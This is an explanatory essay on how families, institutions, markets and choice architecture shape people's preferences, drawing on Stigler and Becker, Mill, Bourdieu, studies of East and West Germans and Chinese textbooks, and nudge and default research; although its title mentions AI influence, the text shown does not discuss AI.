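# How Society Shapes Preferences and Decisions, and What AI Influence Means for Autonomy

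## What does it mean to say that society shapes what people want?

People acquire their wants as they grow up in families, go to school, buy and sell in markets, live under laws, and learn from neighbours and newspapers what a respectable life looks like. Economists study these surroundings mostly to predict behaviour, and sociologists mostly to explain why social arrangements outlast the people in them. Philosophers also ask whether someone whose wants come from her society still runs her own life. All three say that society "shapes" what people want, but they use the phrase for several different processes, some of which do not affect a person's wants at all.

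### The basic terms

A preference is a disposition to rank or choose one thing over another, and "want" is the everyday word for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that a preference compares things, unlike the judgment that tea is good, and that it belongs to somebody, so Ana can prefer tea to coffee whether or not tea is better. A choice is the act of taking one of the available options. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without mentioning mental states, but most economists did not go that far. One reason to distinguish preference from choice is that people have preferences about things they can never choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery.

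Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, found no agreement across the social sciences on how to define "institution." A workable definition, close to common usage in sociology, is a lasting set of rules, roles and expectations, such as a market, a school system or marriage. An institution's structure consists of its roles and how they relate to one another, such as those of head teacher, teacher and pupil in a school. Social structure is the pattern of positions across a whole society, including who has authority over whom and who depends on whom for an income. Structure constrains people, but the sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that it also enables them. Police officers have powers that other citizens lack, and people need a language to make promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* points out that roles don't fully determine what people in them do,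 because no rule covers every contingency and somebody has to interpret it.

Autonomy means self-government. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* distinguishes three kinds. Moral autonomy, as Immanuel Kant understood it, is giving oneself the moral law. Political autonomy is having others respect one's decisions. Personal autonomy is the capacity to decide for oneself and pursue a course in life, often regardless of its moral content. When people worry that their wants come from society, they are worried about personal autonomy. A person has it when she governs her life by her own motives and values, but philosophers disagree about what makes a motive her own.

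### Four routes from surroundings to conduct

In a hypothetical village where few women have paid work, a fourteen-year-old girl is deciding whether to leave school. Her surroundings can affect her decision in four ways.

Social conditions determine what options a person has. For a girl in a rural area, the secondary school may charge fees her family cannot pay, or every employer nearby may hire only men. She may then leave school even though she wants the same things as a girl in the city who stays.

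They supply her beliefs about those options. She has never met a woman who got paid work through schooling, so she concludes that schooling does not lead to paid work. That could be true in her village even if it is false in the town thirty kilometres away.

Society affects people's judgment at the moment of choice. Suppose families must return a form each year to keep a child enrolled in school, and the form arrives during harvest. A tired family puts it aside, and the school takes their daughter off the register. The form doesn't change what the school offers or what she believes about it, and a month later she may want to be there as much as ever. Some psychologists go further and argue that people often have no finished ranking of their options and construct one only when asked, so the wording and occasion of the question affect the answer.

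Finally, they can change her lasting preferences. If people praise her housekeeping for years and never mention her marks, she may come to want a life at home for its own sake. She would then still want it even if the fees fell to zero and a factory opened nearby.

Distinguishing beliefs from lasting preferences takes some care, because many preferences rest on beliefs. People who prefer fluoride toothpaste do so because they think it prevents cavities, and they would lose the preference if they stopped believing it. In a model the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave in 1977, a person assigns a fixed value to every possible world, meaning every complete way the world might turn out. The value of a proposition such as "I stay at school" is the average value of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. New information changes these probabilities, and so can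 reverse her ranking of staying and leaving even though she values each possible world the same as before.

Suppose the girl puts a value of 10 on finishing school and finding paid work, 4 on finishing school and finding none, and 5 on leaving now. If she thinks the chance of finding work is 10 per cent, staying is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so she prefers to leave. Then she meets a nurse from the next valley and raises her estimate to 30 per cent. Staying is now worth 5.8, so she prefers to stay, although the values she puts on the three outcomes are the same as before.

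A second girl also believes the chance is 30 per cent, but she has come to care less about paid work and gives it a value of only 6. For her, staying is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6, so she leaves too.

An onlooker who sees two girls leave school cannot tell which is the pessimist and which does not much want a job. A third girl might have had no school place to give up, and a fourth might have lost hers because a form was not returned. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, observed that preferences and expectations determine choice together. Many combinations of the two could therefore produce the same choice. Watching the same person repeatedly is of limited help, because an observer who does not know the social norms she follows can misread her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest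 who declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were an orange beside it. She might seem to prefer nothing to the apple until the orange appears, and then the apple to nothing. Her choices are consistent, however, if she is following the norm that polite guests do not take the last piece of fruit.

To separate the routes, an investigator has to change one condition while holding the others fixed, for example by abolishing the fee or giving the girls accurate news about jobs in the town, and see who stays. Asking the girls also helps, though they may give the answer their parents expect. The best evidence of a lasting preference is that people keep acting on it after the conditions that produced it have gone. Field studies of preference change look for this evidence.

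### Stable tastes or endogenous preferences

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the University of Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that social scientists could do without the idea of changing tastes. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people, like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Any difference in behaviour would then have to come from differences in prices and incomes, both broadly defined.

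Stigler and Becker argued that people do not get satisfaction directly from the things they buy. Households use goods, time and skill to produce what they really care about, which Stigler and Becker called "commodities". In one of their examples, a person's satisfaction is U(M, Z), where M is her appreciation of music and Z is everything else. She produces M from the time she spends on music and from her musical skill, which grows with past listening. The more she has listened, the more appreciation she gets from each hour. This lowers the "shadow price" of music appreciation, so she consumes more of it. Stigler and Becker would say that she has become better at listening while U has stayed the same, though a friend would say that she has developed a taste for music.

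Stigler and Becker explained custom in the same way. The philosopher John Stuart Mill had claimed that a community's habitual feelings and traditions influence rulers independently of any personal calculation. Stigler and Becker replied that such habits result from investment, because people spend time and effort learning about their environment and how to cope with it. Making a new decision also takes effort, so habit is often the efficient response to a small or temporary change. If this is right, a permanent change should alter the behaviour of the young more than that of the old, even if both want the same things, because older people have skills suited to the old conditions and fewer years in which to benefit from new ones. If a factory in the village starts to hire women, the girl may apply while her mother stays at home, and Stigler and Becker would see no need to suppose that the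 two have different values. They explained advertising similarly. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had written that advertising creates wants, but in their model it persuades households, rightly or wrongly, that they get more out of the product, which amounts to a fall in its price.

The rival idea is that preferences are endogenous, meaning that institutions and experiences partly produce the preferences that social scientists usually use to explain them. If years of housework change what the girl finds satisfying, then U itself has changed. "Few women here have jobs because women here do not want jobs" is then at best a partial explanation, because the lack of jobs helped make women not want them. It is also harder to praise the village's arrangements for giving women what they want.

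Stigler and Becker rightly warned that someone who may assume a change of taste whenever a theory fails can explain anything. They called such assumptions a "convenient crutch". They conceded that their own hypothesis can't be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by how useful its predictions are. But their approach is open to the same objection, because nobody directly observes a stock of musical skill or customary know-how, so an economist can always posit whatever stock would keep tastes constant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely stopped discussing preference change after the paper appeared. The encyclopedia expresses doubt that changes in information can account for every case. Appetites vary with blood sugar and hormones. Children lose interest in games that once delighted them, and it would be strange to say that only their beliefs about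 the games had changed. These examples make it hard to hold that tastes never change, but whether schools or markets change them is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

### Two accounts of how society gets inside a person

Mill's own view of custom was more pessimistic than the one Stigler and Becker answered. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they choose. Someone who does a thing because it is the custom "makes no choice", and so gets no practice in telling what is best or in wanting it. A girl who leaves school at fourteen because girls leave at fourteen never weighs school against home, so she comes to her next decision with less practice than she might have had. Mill thought this could go so far that it no longer occurs to people to want anything except what is customary.

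Mill described a more deliberate process in the education of women. In an 1869 passage that Talairach-Vielmas quotes in a chapter on the Victorian novelist Rhoda Broughton, he called the supposed nature of women "an eminently artificial thing". He compared their upbringing to a hothouse, in which some capacities are forced to grow and others are repressed, for the benefit of the women's masters. This kind of cultivation gives a woman strong wants that suit somebody else, whereas disuse leaves her with weak ones.

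Mill also saw that social training makes it hard to know what women want. Writing about the campaign for women's votes in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he said that nobody could know how many women silently shared the campaigners' hopes, and that many more would share them if they had not been taught to repress such hopes as improper. A woman who hides such a hope and a woman whose training may have kept her from forming one both look content to an observer. This is a strong argument against treating silence as consent, but it also limits what Mill can claim. If women's conduct under present conditions is weak evidence of what they would otherwise want, his own confidence about it needs other support, such as evidence from places where the teaching had already changed.

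The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave the fullest account of how such training could happen without anyone directing it, and he called the result habitus. Wacquant (2016), in *A concise genealogy and anatomy of habitus*, explains it as the way the structures of a society become "deposited inside persons" as lasting dispositions or trained capacities. From early childhood, a person adjusts her expectations, and even her bearing, to the material conditions she grows up in, and the people around her correct her with constant small reminders. In time she forgets that she learned any of this, and it feels like second nature. She then acts on these dispositions in new situations, in ways that tend to recreate the conditions that produced them.

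In the village, this might happen as follows. The girl fetches water while her brother does his homework. She hears her aunt remark that a neighbour's daughter has got above herself. By fourteen she feels that school is for other people, and she leaves without anyone telling her to. Twenty years later, her own daughter grows up in a village where one more woman, her mother, has no paid work.

Bourdieu likened the past stored in habitus to accumulated capital, which brings him surprisingly close to Stigler and Becker, who also thought that experience leaves a stock behind in the person. For Stigler and Becker, this stock changes how easily the girl can get the things she has always wanted, while for Bourdieu it changes what she finds worth wanting. A sociologist who infers habitus from conduct and then uses it to explain that conduct faces the same complaint as an economist who relies on a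 stock of skill that no one can observe. Another worry is that if dispositions always recreate the conditions that formed them, no village would ever change. Bourdieu's partial answer was that dispositions come from the past and so are partly independent of the present. When the factory opens, for example, the girl may find that her sense of what is possible no longer fits her circumstances.

### The puzzle

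The girl would not be freer if society had left her wants alone, because a child whom nobody raised would feel hunger, cold and fear but have no language in which to ask herself what to do about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on the Self* (1999) criticises the standard philosophical pictures of the self for leaving out birth and upbringing and assuming that the chooser already has desires and the skills to rank them. Mill did take upbringing into account. In a line that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he said that a person has a character when his desires express his own nature "as it has been developed and modified by his own culture". If the girl wants to stay at school because a teacher encouraged her, that want comes from other people as much as a wish to leave would have.

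But some shaping does seem to take self-government away. Feminist philosophers describe women who absorb the norms of an unequal society so thoroughly that their central desires favour their own subordination. Such a woman collaborates in her oppression by getting what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the economic model of a self-interested chooser cannot explain why she lacks self-government, because in that model the origin of a desire doesn't matter unless someone used force or fraud.

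So a want can come from society and still be the person's own, and a want can feel entirely her own when there is reason to doubt that it is. Reflection does not obviously settle which wants are her own. If the girl asks herself whether she really wants to leave, she has to answer with standards that she also learned in the village and never chose. Self-government then seems to begin from something the person does not govern, which philosophers call the Ab Initio Problem. A theory of autonomy has to explain how the teacher's encouragement differs from the aunt's remark, given that both influenced a child who had asked for neither.

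## Do institutions change people's preferences?

The puzzle about the teacher and the aunt arises only if the people and institutions around a child really change what she wants. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) draws on psychology, history and experimental economics to argue that economists need this assumption. Two decades earlier, Stigler and Becker had thought economists could do without it. Bowles argues that markets, firms and families influence the values and personalities of the people in them as well as distributing goods, so an economist who treats preferences as fixed will mispredict the effects of a new policy and have no sound way to judge it.

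### Five mechanisms and a test

Bowles uses "preferences" broadly, to cover tastes, moral commitments, habits, addictions and ways of seeing a situation. But he says a changed preference should help explain what someone does outside the institution that changed it. Suppose the factory in the girl's village pays by the piece, and the women who work there start competing with one another. The pay scheme is enough to explain this. If they also begin to compete at home over whose children read best, when nobody is paying them to, the factory has probably changed what they want.

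Bowles identified five ways institutions could change people's preferences. People may see a choice differently when a market-like process has produced it, even if their options are the same. People also like to feel competent and in charge of what they do, and payment or a wide choice of goods can affect those feelings and, in turn, their tastes. Institutions influence norms, because they determine who meets whom, on what terms, and whether a good reputation is worth having. They set the tasks that fill people's days, which can affect their values as well as their skills. They also alter how children acquire values, through child-rearing, schooling and the pressure to conform.

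Some of these meet Bowles's condition more easily than others. A woman who bargains hard at a market stall and shares freely at home may have the same preferences in both places but read the two situations differently. The evidence on tasks is more direct. In 1965 the psychologists Paul Breer and Edwin Locke reported experiments in which they gave people different sets of tasks and then looked for changes in apparently unrelated values. In under four hours, and without mentioning family or way of life, they changed people's attitudes on matters from how to organise a work group to how the individual relates to society. This is the kind of carry-over Bowles had in mind, though changes produced this quickly may not last.

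The psychologist Leon Festinger suggested that such changes might last because people dislike holding opinions that clash with what they do. When a factory worker is promoted to foreman, he has to give orders, and the views he held as a worker conflict with his new job. Festinger expected him to adopt the opinions of other foremen quite quickly.

Bowles expected the effect to vary between markets. Someone buying fruit does not need to know about the seller's character, and neither has any reason to change the other. An employer cannot specify in a contract exactly how hard people will work, so she has reason to care about their work ethic, and if they stay for decades she also has the chance to influence it. *Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter, 2005) looked for such effects in an experiment. Carpenter found that competition encouraged opportunistic behaviour, which people with unchanged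 preferences might adopt in self-defence. But he also found that the market itself reduced participants' concern for others, which is closer to a change in what they wanted.

Bowles admitted that little of the evidence available in 1998 would convince a confirmed sceptic. Most of it came from short experiments or from societies where institutions and values had changed together.

### Passing values from parent to child

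The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier built a simple mathematical model of cultural transmission. Suppose each adult in the village has one of two traits. People with trait a think women should have paid work, and people with trait b think they should not. Let q be the share of adults with trait a, and let each adult raise one child. Parents with trait a succeed in passing it on with probability d_a, and parents with trait b succeed with probability d_b. When a parent fails, the child copies a random adult, who has trait a with probability q.

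A child of a type-a parent therefore ends up with trait a with probability d_a + (1 − d_a)q. A child of a type-b parent does so only if her parent fails and she then happens to copy a type-a adult, which has probability (1 − d_b)q. Weighting these by the shares of the two kinds of parent and simplifying gives the share in the next generation:

q + q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b)

With q = 0.3, d_a = 0.6 and d_b = 0.4, the new share is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.342. If the success rates stay the same, the share passes one half in the fifth generation, so the change is slow even though one group of parents is clearly better at passing on its views. If the two success rates are equal, the share never changes, whether both are high or low.

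In the fuller version of the model, parents choose how hard to try to pass on their own trait. Those in a minority have more reason to try, because their children would otherwise probably pick up the majority's trait from someone else. This can allow both traits to persist indefinitely.

The formula has no term for a school, a law or a television station, so in this model they can affect preferences only by changing the parents' success rates or whom the children copy. The second change can have a large effect. Suppose that every child whose parent fails now copies a schoolteacher, and that all the teachers favour paid work for women (trait a). All the children of type-a parents then end up with trait a, as do the 60 per cent of other children whose parents fail, and the share with trait a rises from 0.3 to 0.72 in a single generation. Real schools are unlikely to be so uniform or so persuasive.

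The model also leaves out migration, differences in family size and anything that might change an adult's mind. The children in it have no preference for copying the majority or the most successful people. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles and Chen (2025) describe models in which people do copy in these ways, and in which a society can settle into any of several states. Two villages with the same schools and employers could then end up with different values because their residents' values differed at the start.

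### East and West Germans after 1990

From 1945 to 1990 East and West Germans lived under different economic systems, and since then they have lived under the same one. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used this history in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* to test whether a regime affects what people want from government. After a dictatorship, people might want as little government as possible, or they might have grown used to a state that provided for them and want that to continue.

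A large household survey asked Germans in 1997 and 2002 who should be responsible for people's financial security in five areas: unemployment, illness, old age, the need for care, and families. The possible answers ran from "only the state" to "only private forces". Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared people who had lived in the East before reunification, wherever they lived when surveyed, with West Germans of similar age, income, education and occupation. In 1997 the East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to favour the state across the five areas. The gap was widest among older people, at 21 to 49 points for those born in or before 1930, compared with 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975.

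Self-interest explains part of this gap. The East was poorer, so people there had more to gain from redistribution. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln took account of the public money flowing into each region, the gap shrank by about a quarter on average. Different beliefs may explain another part. East Germans were more likely to think that social conditions determine a person's chances in life. Someone who thinks so may want the state to help the unemployed even if she cares about the same things as a West German who blames the unemployed for their situation. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found evidence that both this belief and being used to state provision contributed to the gap.

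East Germans showed less solidarity than West Germans in an anonymous three-person game (Ockenfels and Weimann 1999), although one might expect people raised under socialism to be more willing to share with one another. People who expect the state to look after the unlucky may see less need to do it themselves. Whatever the reason, support for a generous welfare state is a poor guide to how someone will treat a stranger.

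### Other explanations for the German gap

Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) showed in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* that East and West Germans differed before the country was divided, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the regime. The dividing line, which the Allies agreed on in 1944, followed old state and provincial boundaries and separated regions with different histories. In the December 1924 election, left-wing parties won 40.6 per cent of the vote in the future East Germany and 25.4 per cent in the future West. The future East also had more blue-collar workers and fewer self-employed people.

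About a fifth of the East's population moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. These migrants had more schooling than local West Germans, and in later surveys they wanted a smaller role for the state. Their departure, like the older political differences, would have left the East more favourable to the state even if communism had not changed anyone's preferences.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln gave two replies to objections of this kind. The first was that the gap is larger among people who spent longer under communism. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because older East Germans might also differ most if a left-wing tradition from before the war was gradually fading, or if those who left before 1961 came mainly from the older generations. The second was that East Germans moved towards Western views between 1997 and 2002, and about two-thirds of the narrowing came from the same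 people giving different answers. People with fixed leanings from before the war would not have changed their answers. This is good evidence that living in reunified Germany changed what people wanted from the state, although it doesn't show how much of the original gap was due to communism.

Events in the 1990s may also have widened the gap before anyone measured it. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, point out that the first survey came seven years after reunification, when East Germans had already experienced rapid privatisation and rising unemployment. Controlling for regional unemployment cuts the estimated effect of having lived in the East by roughly a quarter to a third. Resentment may matter too. *How to explain the German East–West divide* links East Germans' lower trust in state institutions to a widespread sense that West Germans have had the better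 deal. People who feel this way may demand more from the state even if communism did not teach them to.

A preference for state provision does not have to come from communism. *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* compares several groups with West Germans across the same five survey areas. In 1997, Turkish immigrants in West Germany also favoured state provision for illness, families and old age more than West Germans did.

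Becker and colleagues describe work by Laudenbach and co-authors showing that East Germans still invested less in the stock market in the 2000s than West Germans did. Comparisons among East Germans avoid the problem of the border, because they all lived on the same side of it. The effect seems stronger for people from places with more intense communist messaging, such as the regime's "showcase cities". East Germans who had bad experiences of the regime, such as heavy pollution or the suppression of their religion, invested more. This comes close to meeting Bowles's condition, because people carried an attitude formed under one system into a market they had almost no access to under that system.

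Even so, an effect that lasts for decades may be a change in beliefs rather than preferences. Official inflation in East Germany was zero, and prices jumped when reunification ended price controls. Decades later, East Germans still expected substantially higher inflation than West Germans did. They may expect more inflation without disliking it any more than other people do.

### A new politics textbook in China

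East Germany's schools, employers, police and television all changed at about the same time, so the German studies reveal little about the effects of any one of them. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studies a single institution. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new high-school curriculum, including politics textbooks that the government openly intended to shape students' views. Provinces adopted it in different years. In each province, students who entered high school in the first year of the reform used the new books, while those a year ahead kept the old ones until they graduated.

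Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who came from 29 provinces. They used a method called difference in differences. Suppose one province introduced the new books in 2008 and another did so in 2009. In the first province, students who entered high school in 2007 used the old books and those who entered in 2008 used the new ones. In the second province, both groups used the old books, so any difference between them shows how views were changing anyway. Subtracting that difference from the one in the first province gives an estimate of the new books' effect on students' views.

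Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They saw China as more democratic, but were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and of free markets. The government had wanted these changes. The books had no statistically clear effect on students' sense of national identity. The government had also hoped to increase students' concern for the environment, but the books seem to have reduced it. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also valued highly.

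Students in an authoritarian state may have been repeating what they had learned for the exam. However, the survey avoided questions that looked like exam questions, and students who were merely reciting the official line should have favoured protecting the environment. A harder problem is that provinces adopted the books when they had trained enough teachers, not at random. The method removes lasting differences between provinces and, in one version, gradual trends within them, so the timing would bias the results only if something else had affected one year's students and not those just ahead of them. It is also unclear how far the results apply beyond Peking University. Its students presumably studied the textbooks more thoroughly than most, but they may also have been better at seeing through them.

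Much of the change in China was in students' beliefs about how things are. A student could change her mind about how common bribery is and how democratic China is while wanting the same kind of government as before. Scepticism about free markets is closer to a preference, though it too may rest on expectations about what markets do. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Students taught from the new books put less money into stocks and bonds, which fits their distrust of markets. They did not differ clearly in political activity or in how often they had cooperated with members of ethnic minorities. Beijing students had few chances to take part in politics, so we can't learn much from the result on political activity.

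### How large and how lasting the changes are

Germany gives the best idea of the effect's size. If the whole gap in 1997 were due to the regime, forty-five years of communism would have changed the answers of roughly one East German in six or seven. That would be a large effect for a survey of political attitudes, but most East Germans would have given the same answer anyway. The raw figures for 2017 also show a large overlap between the two populations. On unemployment, 74 per cent of East Germans and 69 per cent of West Germans thought the state should be responsible. On support for families, the figures were 48 and 35 per cent.

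The effect has lasted longer than first forecast. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the gap would close 20 to 40 years after reunification if it kept shrinking at the same rate. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln added the 2017 survey and found that it had not kept shrinking at that rate. The gap on unemployment was still closing and might have disappeared by 2025. The gap on illness was still 9.8 points, and at the pace seen since 2002 it would take another 98 years to close. That figure is not a reliable forecast, because it extends a very small change far into the future, but it shows how much the earlier convergence had slowed.

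The gap narrowed more slowly because individuals had largely stopped changing their views. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, the gap on unemployment narrowed by only half a percentage point between 2002 and 2017. In the full sample it narrowed by 6.8 points, mostly because younger people were replacing older ones. West Germans had meanwhile become more favourable to the state, so East Germans were no longer clearly moving away from their old views.

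East Germans' support for state provision does not seem to have depended on agreeing with the regime. In 2018 the survey asked East Germans about their lives before reunification, and Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln used the answers to identify those who had joined the protests and opposition movements of 1989 and 1990. In 1997, these opponents had also clearly favoured state provision more than West Germans did in four of the five areas. They were recalling events from almost thirty years earlier, and some may have exaggerated their part in them. But the result fits the idea that people get used to an institution whether or not they approve of the government that runs it.

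Some of the difference may also have passed to people who never lived under communism. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln studied fewer than 900 people born between 1990 and 1999. Those with at least one East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families and, less certainly, the old. The other three areas showed no clear difference. Being born in the East had no clear effect of its own, but a parent's own answer helped to predict the child's in all five areas. In Bisin and Verdier's terms, this looks like transmission at home rather than copying from the surrounding population. But most people born in the East presumably also have East German parents, so a sample of this size can barely separate the effect of birthplace from that of parentage. Parents and children also share incomes, neighbourhoods and genes, any of which could make their answers similar even if the parents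 taught their children nothing.

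## How much does the setting of a choice affect what is chosen?

East Germans kept some of their views about the state for decades after it had gone. The way a choice is presented can affect a decision much faster, and its effect may end once the person has chosen. In the village, a girl lost her school place because the form arrived during harvest, but what she wanted didn't change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge* drew wide attention to "choice architecture", meaning the way options are presented, including their order, their wording and what happens if nobody chooses. A nudge is a change to choice architecture that leaves every option open.

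### Preferences made while answering

A safe bet offers a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. A long shot offers a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between bets in pairs like this one. About an hour later they asked the students to imagine owning a ticket for each bet and name the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students (73 per cent) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

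Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people set a price by starting from the amount they could win, here $16, and adjusting it down. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize matters less. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this explanation. The relative size of the long shot's prize affected the prices students offered but not their choices, while the size of the possible loss affected their choices but not their prices.

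The students who reversed had rated their original preferences as strongly as those who did not, which suggests they were not indifferent between the bets. Nor do the reversals seem to have come from carelessness because no money was at stake, since they continued in a third experiment, where fourteen students played for real money after long individual instructions. When these students had chosen the safe bet, they still asked more for the long shot about 56 per cent of the time. The opposite mismatch happened only about 11 per cent of the time, although careless mistakes should go in both directions. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, one student had chosen the safe bet three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices. The two psychologists also found reversals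 among casino patrons in Las Vegas, which they reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

If the student had already ranked the two bets, either question should have produced the same ranking. Slovic and Lichtenstein later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it. People can still have preferences beforehand. The two bets in each pair were close in average value, so a small difference in how the question was asked could reverse their ranking, but few people would prefer a certain $4 to a certain $16 however they were asked.

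### Why people stay with the default

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Suppose one firm enrolls a new employee in its pension plan only if she fills in a form, while another enrolls her unless she fills in a form to leave. There are three main explanations for why she might save at the second firm but not at the first.

One is inertia. She means to decide, but the form takes an evening and she keeps putting it off. The effort can be small. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by the economist Choukhmane in which a switching cost of $250, together with frequent job changes and the rules on employer contributions, explains why new staff delay joining the plan and automatically enrolled staff stay in it.

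The default may also work by changing her beliefs, if she assumes that whoever set it knows more about pensions than she does and takes it as advice.

The third explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Say she values the pension contributions at 100 a month and the extra take-home pay at 110, and counts losses double. If she starts outside the plan, joining means gaining 100 and losing pay that she counts as 2 × 110 = 220, so she stays out. If she starts inside it, leaving means gaining 110 and losing contributions that she counts as 2 × 100 = 200, so she stays in. Her choice depends on where she starts, even though she values the pension and the pay the same in both cases.

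A shorter form should weaken inertia, and telling people that the firm picked the default arbitrarily should make them less likely to take it as advice. Neither change would do much to reduce loss aversion. All three effects may operate at once.

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired before and after a company began automatically enrolling new staff in its 401(k), an American workplace savings plan. Participation was significantly higher under automatic enrolment. Many of the new staff also kept the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice.

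The gap in participation between workers who are enrolled automatically and those who are not narrows with time. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* graphs participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment at 3 per cent of pay was introduced. About 25 per cent had joined the plan after one month, 55 per cent after two months and 80 per cent after twenty months. Automatic enrolment brought in more people, and sooner, but most workers hired before it joined without it.

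A default can also reduce saving. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011), Madrian and Shea warned that automatic enrolment might lower total saving after a few years. Their simulations suggested that people who would have chosen a higher rate might stay at the low default.

### What happens to the extra savings

Choi and colleagues studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They estimated that saving rose by an average of 2.6 per cent of income when they used methods like those of the early studies, which looked at the first year of employment and assumed that 85 per cent of staff would accept the yearly increases. Their fullest calculation gave 0.6 per cent. On a salary of $50,000, that is $300 a year instead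 of $1,300.

Several things shrink the gain. Employees who start outside the plan raise their own contributions over time. Across 21 plans with automatic increases, only 43 per cent of employees accepted the first increase and 29 per cent the third. People also change jobs often, and some leave before they have earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions. When they leave, they withdraw 42 per cent of the money in their accounts.

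Nine firms are a small sample, and the long-run figure assumes that people behave the same way at each later job. But Choi and colleagues cite a firm with records on more than two million savers, where 40 per cent of departing workers cashed out everything. Early studies correctly found that defaults have a large effect on who belongs to a plan, but they were a poor guide to how much people would have saved years later.

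*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison of European countries in which organ donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law registers people by default. Many people registered this way may never have thought about donating, so the gap is evidence about who is registered more than about who has decided to donate.

### Comparing people with their neighbours

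People also look to others when they decide. In a field experiment that Mertens and colleagues describe, the economist Hunt Allcott studied more than 600,000 American households, some of which regularly received letters comparing their energy use with that of similar neighbours. Those households cut their use by an average of 2 per cent, about as much as they would have if electricity prices had briefly risen by 11 to 20 per cent.

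This is a small effect, but sending a letter is much easier than passing a price rise. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* also reports a very small average effect for social comparison, based on some of the largest trials in its sample. The letters may have worked by embarrassing people, or by telling them something they did not know, such as that a house like theirs can run on less. In the second case, the households acted on a new belief, and their preferences may not have changed.

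### The dispute over averages

Mertens and colleagues combined more than 440 results from over 200 studies of nudges. Their corrected average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.43, which means the averages of the groups with and without a nudge differed by 0.43 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person in a nudged group would score higher than about 67 per cent of people in a group without the nudge. Changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, had larger effects than information or reminders.

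Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes but not failures. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the results with a method that averages over several models of this bias, and the estimate fell to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got values between −0.01 and 0.08, though it named defaults as an exception to its pessimistic conclusion.

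The title of Maier and colleagues' paper overstates their results. Their full data set fitted an average effect of zero about as well as an average above zero. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.11 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. The evidence against an average effect was strong for nudges that supply information but inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice. They also accepted that some nudges might work even where the average is zero.

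The corrections depend on assumptions too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that 91 per cent of the reported effects are positive. The models behind two of the near-zero estimates assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies many harmful nudges whose results were never published. The same data are also consistent with most nudges doing very little, a few doing a lot and hardly any backfiring. Replication Index's own estimate, using only positive results, is 0.37, with a range of 0.14 to 0.60. That figure leaves out every nudge that backfired, so a government cannot use it to predict the effect of its next nudge.

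An average over such different studies is also hard to interpret. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up the largest effect on food choices in the data, a d of 3.08. It came from a study in which a cafeteria sometimes served 50% larger portions of pasta for the same price, and people given the larger portions ate more. Barbara Rolls, one of the study's researchers, replied that it had involved no nudging.

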